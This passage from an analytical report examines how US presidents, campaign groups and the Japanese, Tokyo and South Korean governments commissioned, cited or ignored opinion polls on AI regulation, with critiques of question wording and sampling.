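Politicians often make decisions before an agency could get permission to poll on them. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. If an agency had begun planning a poll on the idea that day, it could have expected to get permission to start interviewing some time between late November 2025 and late February 2026. The Senate removed the provision within six weeks. Agencies can apply for emergency clearance without the comment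 periods, but only in limited circumstances.

The office that grants clearance is part of the White House budget office. In *Guidance on Agency Survey and Statistical Information Collections*, Graham (2006), then head of the clearance office, reminded departments that the Act requires survey methods suited to the purpose. This review protects the public from badly designed surveys, but it also means that a department needs permission from the president's staff before it can ask people what they think of the president's AI policy. Companies and campaigners can object to a planned survey before interviews begin, whereas in Germany and Canada outsiders see a poll only when the government releases it, up to about six months afterwards.

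The same office generally does not apply the Act to open consultations, such as requests for opinions on social media or at public hearings. When the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, it received more than 10,000. The companies with the most to gain could also comment, so the comments don't measure how many Americans hold a view.

Congress's spending laws also forbid agencies to use money for "publicity or propaganda purposes" that Congress has not authorised. *Video News Releases*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, quotes the clause in full. GAO interprets it as a ban on covert propaganda, purely partisan activity and self-praise by agencies. Protect Democracy (2026), a campaign group, points out that there is no minimum, so an agency can break the rule with a single dollar or a "like" on social media.

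The clause does not mention polls, but research can raise the same doubts as advertising. When members of Congress asked GAO about the Education Department's promotion of a school reform law, they complained about a video made to resemble a news report and an analysis of media coverage, both by the public relations firm Ketchum. A department would risk a charge of partisanship if it asked whether people approve of the president's AI plan, but the risk would be much lower if it asked whether companies should have to test AI systems before sale.

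The ban is weakly enforced in any case. No federal agency monitors the government's public relations work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Relations and Propaganda*, although members of Congress can ask GAO to investigate. In 2004 GAO found that the health department had broken the ban with videos about a Medicare reform, but the Justice Department (2004) disagreed. The ban therefore can't explain why no department runs a regular poll on AI regulation. The delay and the president's ability to poll privately probably matter more.

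### Who pays for the president's polls

Every president from Richard Nixon to George W. Bush hired professional pollsters, according to *Words vs. Deeds* (2003), a study by the Brookings think tank of how presidents paid for them. Earlier presidents had friendly pollsters add questions to existing polls. Nixon's White House ordered its own, which let it choose the dates and subjects. His staff considered the results his property and not Congress's concern. The polls had political overtones, so the White House could not pay for them with government money and turned to the Republican National Committee and private donors, some of them secret.

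The national party committees have usually paid for White House polls since then, and they report their spending to the Federal Election Commission. In the first two years of each presidency, the president's main pollsters received $4.1 million under Ronald Reagan, $1.3 million under George H. W. Bush, $4.8 million under Bill Clinton and $1.7 million under George W. Bush, in 2002 dollars. Clinton's $2.4 million a year is similar in scale to the €2 million a year that Angela Merkel's government spent on its surveys.

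These totals understate the polling a president can see. George W. Bush's pollsters did more than $800,000 of additional work for the Republican campaign committees in Congress, which spent $6.5 million on polling in those two years. The reports to the Commission also list payments but not questions, so they show what the party paid Bush's pollsters but not whether the pollsters asked about tax cuts or war, or how they worded the questions.

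Bush promised during his campaign to ignore polls and focus groups. After he took office, his strategist Karl Rove ran a new White House unit that analysed them. A party adviser dealt with the pollsters, so they seldom met the president and reporters seldom saw them.

The president's party committee is hardly an independent client, because the president picks its chair and can replace one who disappoints him. Scholars Strategy Network (2018), which publishes summaries of academic research, reports that chairs serve 493 fewer days on average when their party holds the White House.

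In Donald Trump's first term, some of the polling became even less visible to the public. According to a CNBC report that Election Law Blog quotes, a non-profit called America First Policies did the kind of work that the Republican National Committee had done for earlier presidents. CNBC described it as a "dark money" group, meaning one that does not have to name its donors. The reporters found more than 50 documents through an obscure page on the group's website. The group and the committee denied coordinating.

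### Choosing a policy or choosing the words for it

Most researchers who have studied these polls think that presidents used them mainly for persuasion. According to the theory of "crafted talk" in Jacobs and Shapiro's *Politicians Don't Pander*, politicians want both to enact the policies that they and their party's activists prefer and to win the next election. When these goals conflict, they keep the policy and use polls to find words and arguments that will win people over. Rather than persuade voters on the merits, they usually repeat a message that makes people judge a proposal by a convenient standard, as Republicans did when they talked about "big government". The Republican consultant Frank Luntz and Clinton's pollster Dick Morris both admitted to the practice. Politicians, in their account, "don't use a poll to reshape a program, but to reshape your argumentation".

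Clinton's attempt to reform health insurance in 1993 and 1994 is the main case in the book. Jacobs and Shapiro conclude that ideology, personal preferences and the demands of allies determined the plan, and that the White House tracked opinion to present it well. Support fell by about 20 percentage points between September 1993 and the following summer, so crafted talk failed despite the president's large polling budget. They think crafted talk works better against a reform than for one, since opponents only need to make people uncertain. They also note that pollsters kept asking about Clinton's plan but seldom about a single public insurer, which had no chance of passing. Bourdieu had made the same complaint about French polls on education.

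Daniel Yankelovich, a veteran pollster, drew a different lesson in The American Prospect. Early polls showed majority support for the plan, which encouraged Clinton to think he could overcome any doubts. But people had not yet thought through the drawbacks, and much of the support vanished once they did. On this account, the polls did inform Clinton but misled him. Both explanations may be right, because a president can choose a plan for his own reasons and then persist because of a misleading poll.

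Jacobs and Shapiro accept that polls sometimes affect policy. They say opinion research influenced Clinton's decision to raise the minimum wage in the summer of 1996 and smaller matters such as his support for school uniforms, and they expect politicians to follow opinion more closely when a presidential election is near. According to Hill's *Another nail in Democracy's coffin*, they found that Congress agreed with the public on social policy 67 per cent of the time in the late 1980s and 36 per cent in the 1990s. Such agreement does not prove that anyone followed a poll.

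Better evidence of responsiveness comes from Reagan's private polls. Druckman and Jacobs (2007), in *Segmented Representation*, compared them with what Reagan later said in public. From the polls they took the share of people on the conservative side of each issue and the share who called themselves conservative. They then scored Reagan's statements from 1 (liberal) to 5 (conservative), using all his news conferences and national addresses and a random half of everything else. They sorted the issues into 98 areas and averaged the scores by month. In simplified form, their model is

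*S*ₜ = α + ρ*S*ₜ₋₁ + β₁*O* + β₂*C* + β₃*G* + ε

where *S*ₜ is how conservative Reagan sounded on an issue in a given month and *S*ₜ₋₁ is how conservative he had sounded before. *O* is public opinion on the issue, *C* is the share of the public calling itself conservative, and *G* is opinion within a particular group of voters. The polls had to be at least a month old. If β₃ is positive, Reagan's statements leaned towards that group's view by more than the opinion of the whole public would explain.

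The White House chose carefully which groups' opinions to analyse separately. About two-thirds of its questions on issues concerned domestic policy, and it analysed 71 per cent of the domestic results separately for independents, people with high incomes, Baptists or Catholics. When it polled on defence spending, it nearly always looked separately at Republicans.

| Subject of Reagan's statements | Whose opinion they followed | Whose they did not |
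|---|---|---|
| Domestic policy | The public on the specific issue, and independents more strongly | – |
| Taxes, spending and Social Security | The public to some extent, and high earners much more | – |
| Family values and crime | Baptists and born-again Protestants | Catholics and the public as a whole |
| Foreign policy | The share of people calling themselves conservative | The public on the specific issue |
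| Defence spending | Republicans, and the share calling themselves conservative | Independents and Democrats, whose views he moved against |

The general effects were modest. When public opinion on domestic issues was 10 per cent more conservative than average, Reagan's statements were about 4 per cent more conservative. The equivalent figure for foreign policy and the public's general ideology was 8.5 per cent.

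Reagan therefore seems to have listened, though mostly to groups, such as Baptists, whose votes his party wanted to win or keep. But the model measures only what he said, and he may not have acted on it. It also lacks the separate constant for each issue that Durovic and Schnatterer used for Germany, because opinion on most issues barely moved during his presidency. The results therefore come largely from comparing one issue with another. Reagan sounded more conservative on subjects where these groups were more conservative, but a Republican president with good instincts might have done so without polls. Controlling for his earlier statements removes only part of this problem.

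Druckman and Jacobs later studied the private polls of Lyndon Johnson, Nixon and Reagan in a book, *Who Governs?*. According to MinnPost (2015), they argue that as polling spread, presidents used it to manipulate opinion, which let them govern for their most powerful supporters while, they believed, staying popular. This view is harsher than that of the 2007 paper but compatible with it, because a president who tells each group what it likes to hear may be both responding to that group and distracting it.

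How far these findings apply to AI is uncertain. They rely on the private records of three presidents, the last of whom left office in January 1989, before the World Wide Web existed. Reagan's staff had to pay to learn what Baptists thought about crime. A White House today can read several free polls on AI every month, and Bush's staff were already analysing news organisations' surveys in 2003. Private polls may now matter less for learning what the public wants and more for testing phrases, which free polls do badly. If so, a larger share of private polling now serves crafted talk, but nobody can check that against Trump's records yet.

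### Congress or the states

The dispute over state AI laws is the best-documented recent case of White House policy conflicting with poll results. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding a similar provision to the annual defence bill. In December Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. In 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, put forward a bill that would set federal rules and override many state ones. Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, say that differing state laws would hold American companies back.

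Much of the polling came from opponents of the ban. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that favours tighter rules for technology companies, commissioned YouGov twice. In mid-2025, 55 per cent of 763 voters opposed the ban and 18 per cent supported it, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*. In November, 57 per cent opposed it and 19 per cent supported it, a change within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. About a quarter had no view in each poll.

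Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, hired Echelon Insights, a firm co-founded by a well-known Republican pollster, to run its poll. In *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, the group's chief executive, James Steyer, gave three reasons to drop the ban from the budget bill. The third was that "the American people hate it". The other two, about budget rules and states' rights, did not depend on a poll, so this was a legitimating use of polling by an opponent of the government. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, also published a poll. Two other pollsters had no stake in the outcome. YouGov (2025) put a one-line question to 14,928 adults on its own initiative, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 people in February and March 2026.

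| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | Adding a provision to "a military spending bill" that would block states from regulating AI | 57% opposed, 19% in favour |
| YouGov, November 2025 | "The federal government blocking states from passing their own laws regulating AI" | No answer above 30%, and no two answers together above 50% |
| Demand Progress, December 2025 | Which of two views of a bill preventing state AI laws came closer to their own | 52% against, 35% in favour |
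| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | Whether the federal government or the states "should take the lead on regulating" AI | 52% federal, 15% states, 33% not sure |

Support for the federal side ranges from 19 to 52 per cent, depending on the wording. The institute's question mentions a military spending bill, so some people may have objected to hiding an AI rule in a defence budget rather than to the rule itself. The question described the plan fairly, but the result is a poor guide to what people think of preemption. YouGov's version left out the defence bill. If two of its five answers expressed opposition, as is usual, at most half of the sample opposed the idea, although the survey covered all adults, not only voters.

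Annenberg's 52 per cent for federal leadership looks like the most favourable result for the administration, but it isn't evidence of support for the 2025 ban on state rules. People who want Washington to lead may still want states to add rules of their own, and the question doesn't distinguish between a federal law that lets states go further and one that doesn't. The ban would also have put no federal rules in place of the state ones. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want federal leadership, by 57 to 48 per cent, even though Democratic politicians did much of the resisting. In the same poll, 65 per cent of respondents, and 53 per cent of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

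Another survey, in May 2025, let people choose both levels of government, and more than 70 per cent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). This view may be closest to what most people think, but supporters of the ban and Annenberg's either-or question left little room for it.

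The campaign groups' polls were also written to put pressure on particular politicians. Demand Progress asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported the bill. It also told respondents that the bill came mainly from "Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress", then asked whether Democratic leaders should support or oppose it. Most Democrats would oppose almost anything introduced that way. In its press release *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*, the group announced that 70 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of independents wanted the party's leaders to oppose the ban. But according to its results sheet, interviewers asked this question only of people who had called themselves Democrats. The "independents" must therefore have been independents in some other sense, perhaps by voter registration, and independent voters in general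 were not asked. The European Commission made similar mistakes in its press release on AI at work.

Tech Oversight (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, polled 866 likely voters in Obernolte's district and 637 in Trahan's in May 2026. It published the results with a statement that Obernolte and Trahan's bill "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The two local polls are weak evidence of national opinion, but they matter to the two representatives, who have to win those seats.

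The best check on all these sponsors is a poll by an organisation with no bill to promote. The Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, run such polls together. In October 2026 they found that 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Three weeks earlier, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) had reported a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. Part of the 14-point gap may come from polling voters rather than all adults, and part from the wording of the questions.

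A Reuters/Ipsos survey that month similarly found that most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough and wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). So the campaigners were right that the public wants more restraint. The independent polls do not confirm their more specific claim, that Americans reject federal preemption by three to one, because hardly any of those polls included a question about it.

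The administration also had reason to be cautious about opposition from Republicans. The Institute for Family Studies reported that 43 per cent of Trump voters opposed the defence-bill provision, more than supported it. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption, and the White House told Utah Republicans that it opposed their AI safety bill, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026). In *Trump and AI* (2026), a September 2026 online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 19 per cent approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52 per cent disapproved. Among Republicans, 40 per cent approved, 18 per cent disapproved and 42 per cent were unsure.

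The Senate's vote matched public opinion, but senators also heard from governors and state officials who wanted to keep their powers. The White House then sought to limit state AI laws through an executive order, which needs no vote in Congress. Jacobs and Shapiro would expect the president to keep the policy that he and his industry allies preferred, since many of his own voters had no settled view and ignoring the others probably carried little political risk. The episode fits the Reagan evidence less well, because Trump's statements on state AI laws did not follow his base. High earners or donors may have mattered more, but the published polls can't show whether they did.

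### Frank questions that nobody else can read

Private polling has advantages for a president who wants to learn from it. His pollsters don't need clearance, so they can ask about a bill the week it comes up. They can also ask which argument for preemption alarms parents least, or whether Republicans would forgive him for dropping it. Some of the insiders in Saskatchewan expected private polls to have more impact for this reason.

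But the party that pays for these polls exists to win elections, and archival evidence suggests that this goal shapes the questions. Reagan's White House sorted the public into groups that it hoped to add to its coalition. A president can use such a poll to learn how many independents he would lose over state AI laws. Questions about whether people want hiring software tested before sale, similar to those in the British and EU surveys, are much less likely to be included unless the answers would affect votes.

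Private polls also let presidents and parties choose what the public sees. They can leak a favourable result to a friendly journalist and keep an unfavourable one private for decades. 538, a site that analyses polls, advises readers to ask first why they are seeing a party's internal poll. Campaign groups also choose what to publish, but their questionnaires are often public, so readers can discover that the people Demand Progress counted as independents called themselves Democrats. If the White House tested the idea of preemption before the order of December 2025, outsiders can't find out what it asked, or whether it went ahead despite learning that people opposed the idea.

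Private polling probably gives presidents franker political advice than a published survey would, and gives the public less influence over AI policy. A European commissioner who goes against 80 per cent of respondents in a published poll faces questions from journalists, as the Commission did over the AI omnibus, whereas an American president can go against a private poll without having to explain the decision.

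The Paperwork Reduction Act is a serious obstacle to a quick poll on a bill that Congress may drop within weeks, but it doesn't justify leaving polling on AI to parties and campaigners. Clearance can last for up to three years, so an agency that asked the same few questions every year would only occasionally need to renew it. Questions that had been through two rounds of public comment, from both industry and its critics, would also be harder to dismiss as loaded than those in any poll either side has paid for so far.

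## Japan and South Korea: ministry surveys around new AI laws

Japan's government relied on other organisations' published surveys to make the case for its AI law, so it could choose which results to quote but not which questions were asked. In February 2025 its advisers quoted a finding that 77 per cent of people in Japan thought AI needed regulation, then recommended a law with no penalties.

### A law built on guidance

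Japan's parliament passed the law known as the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. The Act sets out principles for AI research and use, creates a headquarters within the cabinet and requires a national AI plan. The government must write guidelines that follow international norms. It can also investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. Companies that use AI in their business must cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

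### The survey behind the 77 per cent

In July 2024 Japan's government set up the AI Institutional Study Group, a panel of academics, lawyers, company representatives and a consumer adviser, to consider whether AI needed a law. The group's interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), drew on four surveys of attitudes to AI. The official English summary, *Overviews of Interim Report*, sums up their findings only as "there are many concerns over AI".

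Two of the surveys came from consultancies, KPMG (with the University of Queensland) and PwC. The others came from the market research firm Cross Marketing and from GLOCOM, a research centre at the International University of Japan. Shinichi Yamaguchi, an associate professor at GLOCOM, sits on the AI Strategic Council, the panel's parent body.

| Survey | Who answered | What the panel took from it |
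|---|---|---|
| KPMG and the University of Queensland, 2022 | About 1,000 people in Japan | 13% think current rules make AI safe to use; 77% think AI needs regulation |
| PwC, 2023 | 331 Japanese companies | Companies fear unstable quality and systems they cannot explain |
| Cross Marketing, 2023 | 1,345 white-collar workers who had heard of generative AI | 30% associate it with a mixture of fact and falsehood |
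| GLOCOM, 2024 | 4,000 people | 66% want the government to strengthen legal measures against misuse and crime |

The panel's text presents the companies' fears and the public's demands as if the same people had expressed both. Microsoft objected during the public consultation that one sentence combined two separate matters and could mislead readers. The panel's secretariat noted the comment but did not change the sentence.

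The two figures the panel put first come from the KPMG study. Its Japanese edition, *AIは信頼できるか* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), describes a survey of 17,193 people in 17 countries. Respondents came from online panels, and each national sample was matched to the population by age, sex and region. In Japan, 13 per cent thought existing rules, laws and safeguards were enough, the lowest share in any country surveyed, and 77 per cent wanted regulation, which was about average.

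The interviews took place in September and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The panel's report opens with the leap in generative AI since then, so its main evidence of public opinion predates the technology that most concerned the panel. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, researchers had already begun interviewing for a newer edition of the survey in November 2024, and they found that 70 per cent of people across 47 countries thought regulation was needed.

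The panel also did not report who Japanese respondents thought should regulate AI. In the 2022 survey, 61 per cent favoured regulation by industry and 55 per cent regulation by government. Since 77 per cent wanted AI regulated, at least 22 per cent must have wanted regulation but not by the government. Nearly half had little or no confidence in the government's handling of AI. These results would have supported a business-led approach much better than the 77 per cent figure did. The panel probably left them out because it was explaining at that point why Japan, which had relied on guidelines, should consider a law at all.

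### Why the panel left out penalties

None of the study group's reasons for avoiding penalties drew on public opinion. The group accepted that penalties make rules easier to enforce, but thought they could hold back the industries they cover, take a long time to define precisely and adapt slowly to new technology. It argued that a law stating companies' duties has some effect on their conduct even without a penalty. It also pointed out that existing laws had dealt with several crimes involving AI, such as fake sexual videos of celebrities and a computer virus written with a chatbot.

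The panel's most distinctive argument was that Japanese companies are unusually careful to obey the law, so new regulation might make them postpone research and services more than necessary. It recommended that the government respect companies' initiative and regulate by law only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work.

JEITA, the electronics industry association, replied that many of the generative AI systems used in Japan come from foreign companies, so the conduct of Japanese companies was a poor basis for the policy. If the panel was right about Japanese companies, its approach would also do least to deter unscrupulous foreign suppliers.

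Other research suggested that Japanese companies were less opposed to legislation than this argument implies. *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (Ogawa, 2024), a University of Tokyo study of companies' and citizens' views on AI regulation, reports interviews with ten large companies and three medical start-ups in early 2023. Seven favoured rules that become stricter as the risk grows. Six worried that strong legislation could hinder innovation, while three thought that having rules to meet could encourage it. These numbers count only the companies that raised each point, so they don't measure how many agreed with it.

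Ogawa also held group interviews with 12 citizens in November 2022. They regarded legal protection of personal data as a minimum and wanted people to stay involved when AI judges job applicants or insurance claims, but they did not want rules so detailed that they blocked useful services. Ogawa concluded that companies and citizens would both accept legislation where it was necessary, and criticised the government for using guidelines in areas that called for law. NEC, a technology company that helped fund the study, had no obvious interest in that conclusion. The conclusion rests on a small and selected group, but the study was available three months before the panel reported and is not among the four surveys the panel summarised.

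### A bill drafted during the consultation

From 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, people could ask for penalties directly in a public consultation on the panel's draft. The AI Institutional Study Group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025) reports that the panel received 4,557 comments, 340 from 38 organisations and the rest from 1,868 individuals.

Individuals wrote most about the section on laws and guidelines, which drew 975 of their comments. According to the secretariat's summary, they considered existing law and guidelines inadequate and wanted regulation with penalties. They also wanted developers to disclose their training data and the panel to include artists and other rights holders. Organisations asked for clear definitions, consistency with other countries' rules and limits on what the government could demand of companies. Japan's New Economy association, a business lobby, said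 that penalties could discourage research.

In response to comments from individuals, the secretariat added that the government's guidelines should cover measures to reduce inappropriate output and support transparency about training data. It did not add penalties. One commenter proposed that Japan aim to be the country with the least anxiety about generative AI, rather than the easiest place to develop it. The secretariat replied that future policymakers could take the idea into account.

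The comments don't show how many Japanese people wanted penalties. The individuals who commented were volunteers who sent more than two comments each on average, and people whose pictures or voices had been used to train AI had more reason than most to write. But many of them asked for penalties, an option that none of the surveys cited by the panel offered.

The timing suggests that their demands had little chance of changing the main decision. Another document from January 2025, the Cabinet Office's *内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), explains the AI bill clause by clause to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, whose lawyers check government bills. Its contents list has chapters on principles, policies, the national plan and the new headquarters, but none on penalties. Given the document's date, officials must have written it either while the consultation was open or in the last eight days of January, after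 it closed. The panel did not adopt its final text until 4 February.

The fieldwork ended before the panel began to decide, so the surveys could have informed its decisions, but they did not ask respondents whether companies that break AI rules should be punished or what they would give up for stricter rules. The panel's record lists hearings with companies, academics and the city of Kobe, but no survey of its own. The Cabinet Office has long run official opinion polls, but the panel cited none of those on AI. The 77 per cent figure therefore served to justify having a law but gave no guidance on what the law should contain.

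### Anxiety as an obstacle to using AI

When the Cabinet Office explained the bill to the government's lawyers, it used survey evidence of public anxiety mainly to explain why Japan used so little AI. A government white paper had found that 9.1 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46.3 per cent in the United States and 56.3 per cent in China. The Cabinet Office argued that the bill's principle of transparency was needed partly to overcome this reluctance.

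It cited two surveys. A private think tank ran the first in June and July 2024. Among people who did not want to use AI or felt unable to, more than half gave at least one of seven worries as a reason, including accuracy, safety, privacy and accountability. A majority is easy to reach when seven worries are counted together, and up to half of those asked mentioned none of them.

The second was an opinion poll from March and April 2024. The officials did not name the pollster. About 80 per cent of people who had used AI felt more hope than anxiety about its spread, while about 70 per cent of those who had not used it felt more anxiety than hope. The officials concluded that Japan had to relieve people's anxiety to get more of them to use AI.

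The figures do not establish that conclusion, though it may be right. People who expect AI to be useful are more likely to try it, so some of the difference would exist even if anxiety kept nobody away. If anxiety does keep people away, the government still has to find out what would reassure them, such as better explanations of the technology or penalties for companies that misuse it.

The Act leans towards explaining AI to the public. Under one article, citizens should deepen their understanding of AI and try to cooperate with government policy. Officials said this was necessary because people had "vague" concerns (*漠然とした懸念*) and needed correct knowledge of the risks and benefits. In their forewords to the UK tracker, British ministers similarly treated public concern as something to address so that AI could spread.

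A newspaper poll from the same two months, March and April 2024, suggests that many people wanted legal regulation as well as information. According to The Japan News' *89% seek regulation of AI-generated misinformation in Japan* (2024), the Yomiuri Shimbun surveyed people across the country by post. Eighty-nine per cent said the government needed to regulate AI-generated misinformation by law, and 86 per cent feared that such misinformation could manipulate public opinion. Eighty-two per cent wanted copyright law changed to prevent unauthorised use of protected works.

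The dates fit the unnamed poll in the officials' paper, though that doesn't prove it was the same one. If it was, the officials quoted its result on hope and anxiety but left out that nearly nine in ten people wanted legislation.

The question behind the 89 per cent figure, as reported, was about misinformation, which few people would defend, and included no drawback such as the risk that the government might restrict legitimate speech. A newspaper publisher also has its own interest in copyright rules for AI. The result is reasonable evidence that people wanted a law against misinformation, but weak evidence that they wanted strict rules for AI in general.

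### Seven days and 400 characters

Because the Act has no penalties, much of its effect depends on the guidelines. The Cabinet Office held a consultation on the draft guidelines from 5 to 11 December 2025. Its call for comments, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の適正性確保に関する指針（案）に関する御意見の募集について* (2025), required people to write in Japanese, give the page and line they were commenting on, and keep each comment, including reasons, to 400 characters. People commenting by post had to send their comments by 10 December.

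The Cabinet Office said it wanted the guidelines to reflect the public's views, but it promised no individual replies. The earlier consultation had lasted four weeks, and the secretariat had answered the main comments in writing. A lawyer who already knew the draft could easily meet the conditions for the second consultation, but a parent who had just heard about it would have found them much harder to meet. Both consultations could at least bring errors and objections to officials' attention.

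### What a survey of users leaves out

Several months after the Act came into force, the Consumer Commission, an advisory body on consumer policy within the Cabinet Office, commissioned a survey of people who use generative AI. An online screening of 30,001 people aged ten and over identified users, and 1,442 of them answered the main questionnaire between 16 and 18 February 2026. The respondents were 103 males and 103 females in each of seven age groups, from teenagers to people over 70. *生成ＡＩ利用者の利用実態に関するアンケート結果* (2026), dated 4 June, reports the results.

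The survey's main strength is that its equal groups make it easy to compare ages. Among teenagers, 40 per cent of boys and 44 per cent of girls said they relied on AI so much that they spent less time thinking for themselves, compared with 23 per cent of all users. More than half of teenage girls used AI in daily life to talk through personal problems, and 63 per cent trusted its advice on relationships. These results could help the Commission, whose job is consumer protection, decide whom to protect and from what.

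About 57 per cent of users said that AI had improved their lives on balance, and 1.5 per cent said it had made them worse. But when the survey listed bad effects, only 46 per cent said they had experienced none, so more than half reported some harm.

People who have stopped using AI because it misled or upset them are unlikely to be in the sample, so the 1.5 per cent cannot show how often AI does serious damage. The survey also omits people who have never tried AI, including those who avoid it on principle and those affected by other people's use of it, such as people whose faces appear in fake videos.

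The poll that the Cabinet Office cited in January 2025 shows how much this can matter. About 80 per cent of users were mainly hopeful, compared with at most 30 per cent of non-users. If 9.1 per cent of the population used AI, the share who were mainly hopeful would be at most

0.091 × 80 + 0.909 × 30 ≈ 35 per cent.

A survey of users alone would have reported 80. Use has grown since then, so the gap today is probably smaller. The Consumer Commission was studying how people use AI, and its sample suited that purpose. The results would be misleading only if a minister quoted them as the opinion of the Japanese public. The survey could still inform consumer rules for chatbots, but it came too late to affect the Act or the guidelines the government had consulted on in December.

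### Tokyo's survey of residents

In July 2025, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government published a strategy promoting the use of AI in public services and across society. It then commissioned MM Research Institute to survey residents aged 15 and over, including people who do not use AI. The government's report, *都民の AI に関する意識調査* (2026), gives the survey's purpose as regularly tracking residents' attitudes and knowledge and reflecting them in policy. Fieldwork ran from 7 November 2025 to 16 January 2026, and the full results came out in February.

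The sample of 10,082 is very large, but 9,521 of those people answered online, 500 by post and 61 in person. The stated rate of 98.5 per cent is the share of returned questionnaires that were valid (10,082 out of 10,234), not the response rate, which would probably be much lower.

The survey gave respondents the option of rejecting the city's plans. When asked how far they would accept AI in public services such as ward office counters, 23 per cent did not want it used at all, 29 per cent wanted it only to assist staff, 35 per cent wanted a person to make the final decision, and 12 per cent were happy for AI to act in a person's place. The survey also found that 73 per cent thought AI-generated content should, or probably should, carry a label, and two-thirds felt at least some reluctance about AI being trained on their personal data.

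Some of the 23 per cent who rejected AI may not have meant it, though their response seems to be the most useful warning for the city. Nearly 7 per cent of the sample, or about 685 people, said they hardly used the internet. Only 561 people answered by post or in person, so more than a hundred must have said so on an online form.

The youngest group's answers are even odder. Among teenagers, 17 per cent said they hardly used the internet, compared with 9 per cent of people over 70, and 22 per cent said they had never heard of AI, compared with 3 per cent. Teenagers were also more likely to reject AI in public services (33 per cent) and to have no reluctance at all about AI learning from their data (31 per cent). These last two answers express opposite attitudes, but all four come last in the list of options as the city printed it. A plausible explanation is that some young people were clicking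 the final option to finish quickly.

This would make the 23 per cent too high. It would also explain why the city learned so little when it asked people why they rejected AI in public services. The two most common answers were that they did not know how to use it (38 per cent) and "other" (32 per cent), which was again the last option listed. Among the teenagers who rejected AI, 54 per cent chose "other". The city could test this explanation by randomising the order of the options, as the Eurobarometer's pollsters began to do for one question in 2006.

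The strategy was already in place when fieldwork began, so the survey could influence how Tokyo promoted AI but not whether it did. For example, the city could offer classes to the age groups that want them: 45 per cent of those over 70 wanted courses on using AI and its risks, compared with 22 per cent of teenagers. The most common response to the same question, from 41 per cent of all residents, was that they wanted nothing in particular from the city. A city that polls to inform its decisions might respond by spending less on AI education, or by spending mainly on older people.

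### South Korea: a similar opinion and a different law

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, the day the Japanese panel discussed its draft report. The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026. Like Japan's, it promotes the AI industry, but it also requires companies to tell people when a service uses generative AI and to take extra precautions with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The government can impose fines of up to 30 million won, about 20,000 US dollars, though it promised a grace period of at least a year.

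Koreans and Japanese gave similar answers to the question that the Japanese panel cited first. Gillespie and colleagues report that only 13 per cent of people in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea thought existing safeguards were enough, the lowest figures in the study. South Korea's law has fines and Japan's has none, so dissatisfaction with existing rules was compatible with either kind of law. This is further evidence that Japan's government could not have used the finding to decide which kind of law to write.

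Better education about AI might make some people in Japan more satisfied with the rules, but South Korea's example suggests that it would not be enough by itself. In the same study, Japanese respondents rated their own understanding of AI the lowest of all 17 countries, while South Koreans were among the highest. Yet hardly more people in South Korea than in Japan considered the rules sufficient. Elsewhere, knowledge of AI and satisfaction with its rules tended to go together. Younger people, graduates and managers knew more about AI and were also more inclined to think existing safeguards sufficient. In India and China, where understanding was also among the highest, between 74 and 80 per cent of people thought so.

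South Korea's science ministry, which is responsible for the Act, has run its own surveys on AI's safety, trustworthiness and benefits. How much weight they deserve depends on their dates and on how the ministry recruited respondents. Results published before the Assembly voted on 26 December 2024 could have influenced the vote. Later results could affect only undecided matters, such as the detailed rules for high-impact systems and the length of the grace period.

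Japan and South Korea made different choices about whether to fine companies. To inform that choice, a survey would have to ask whether people wanted companies fined even if some services reached the market later. A general question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks isn't enough to guide that decision.

Recruitment could change the headline more than either of these. An online survey that anyone can fill in tends to attract people who already follow AI. On the Japanese figures for hope and anxiety, if half of the volunteers were users, up to 55 per cent of them would be mainly hopeful (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30), compared with at most 35 per cent of the population in the earlier calculation. A ministry could then truthfully announce that most participants were mainly hopeful about AI, even though most of the population was not.
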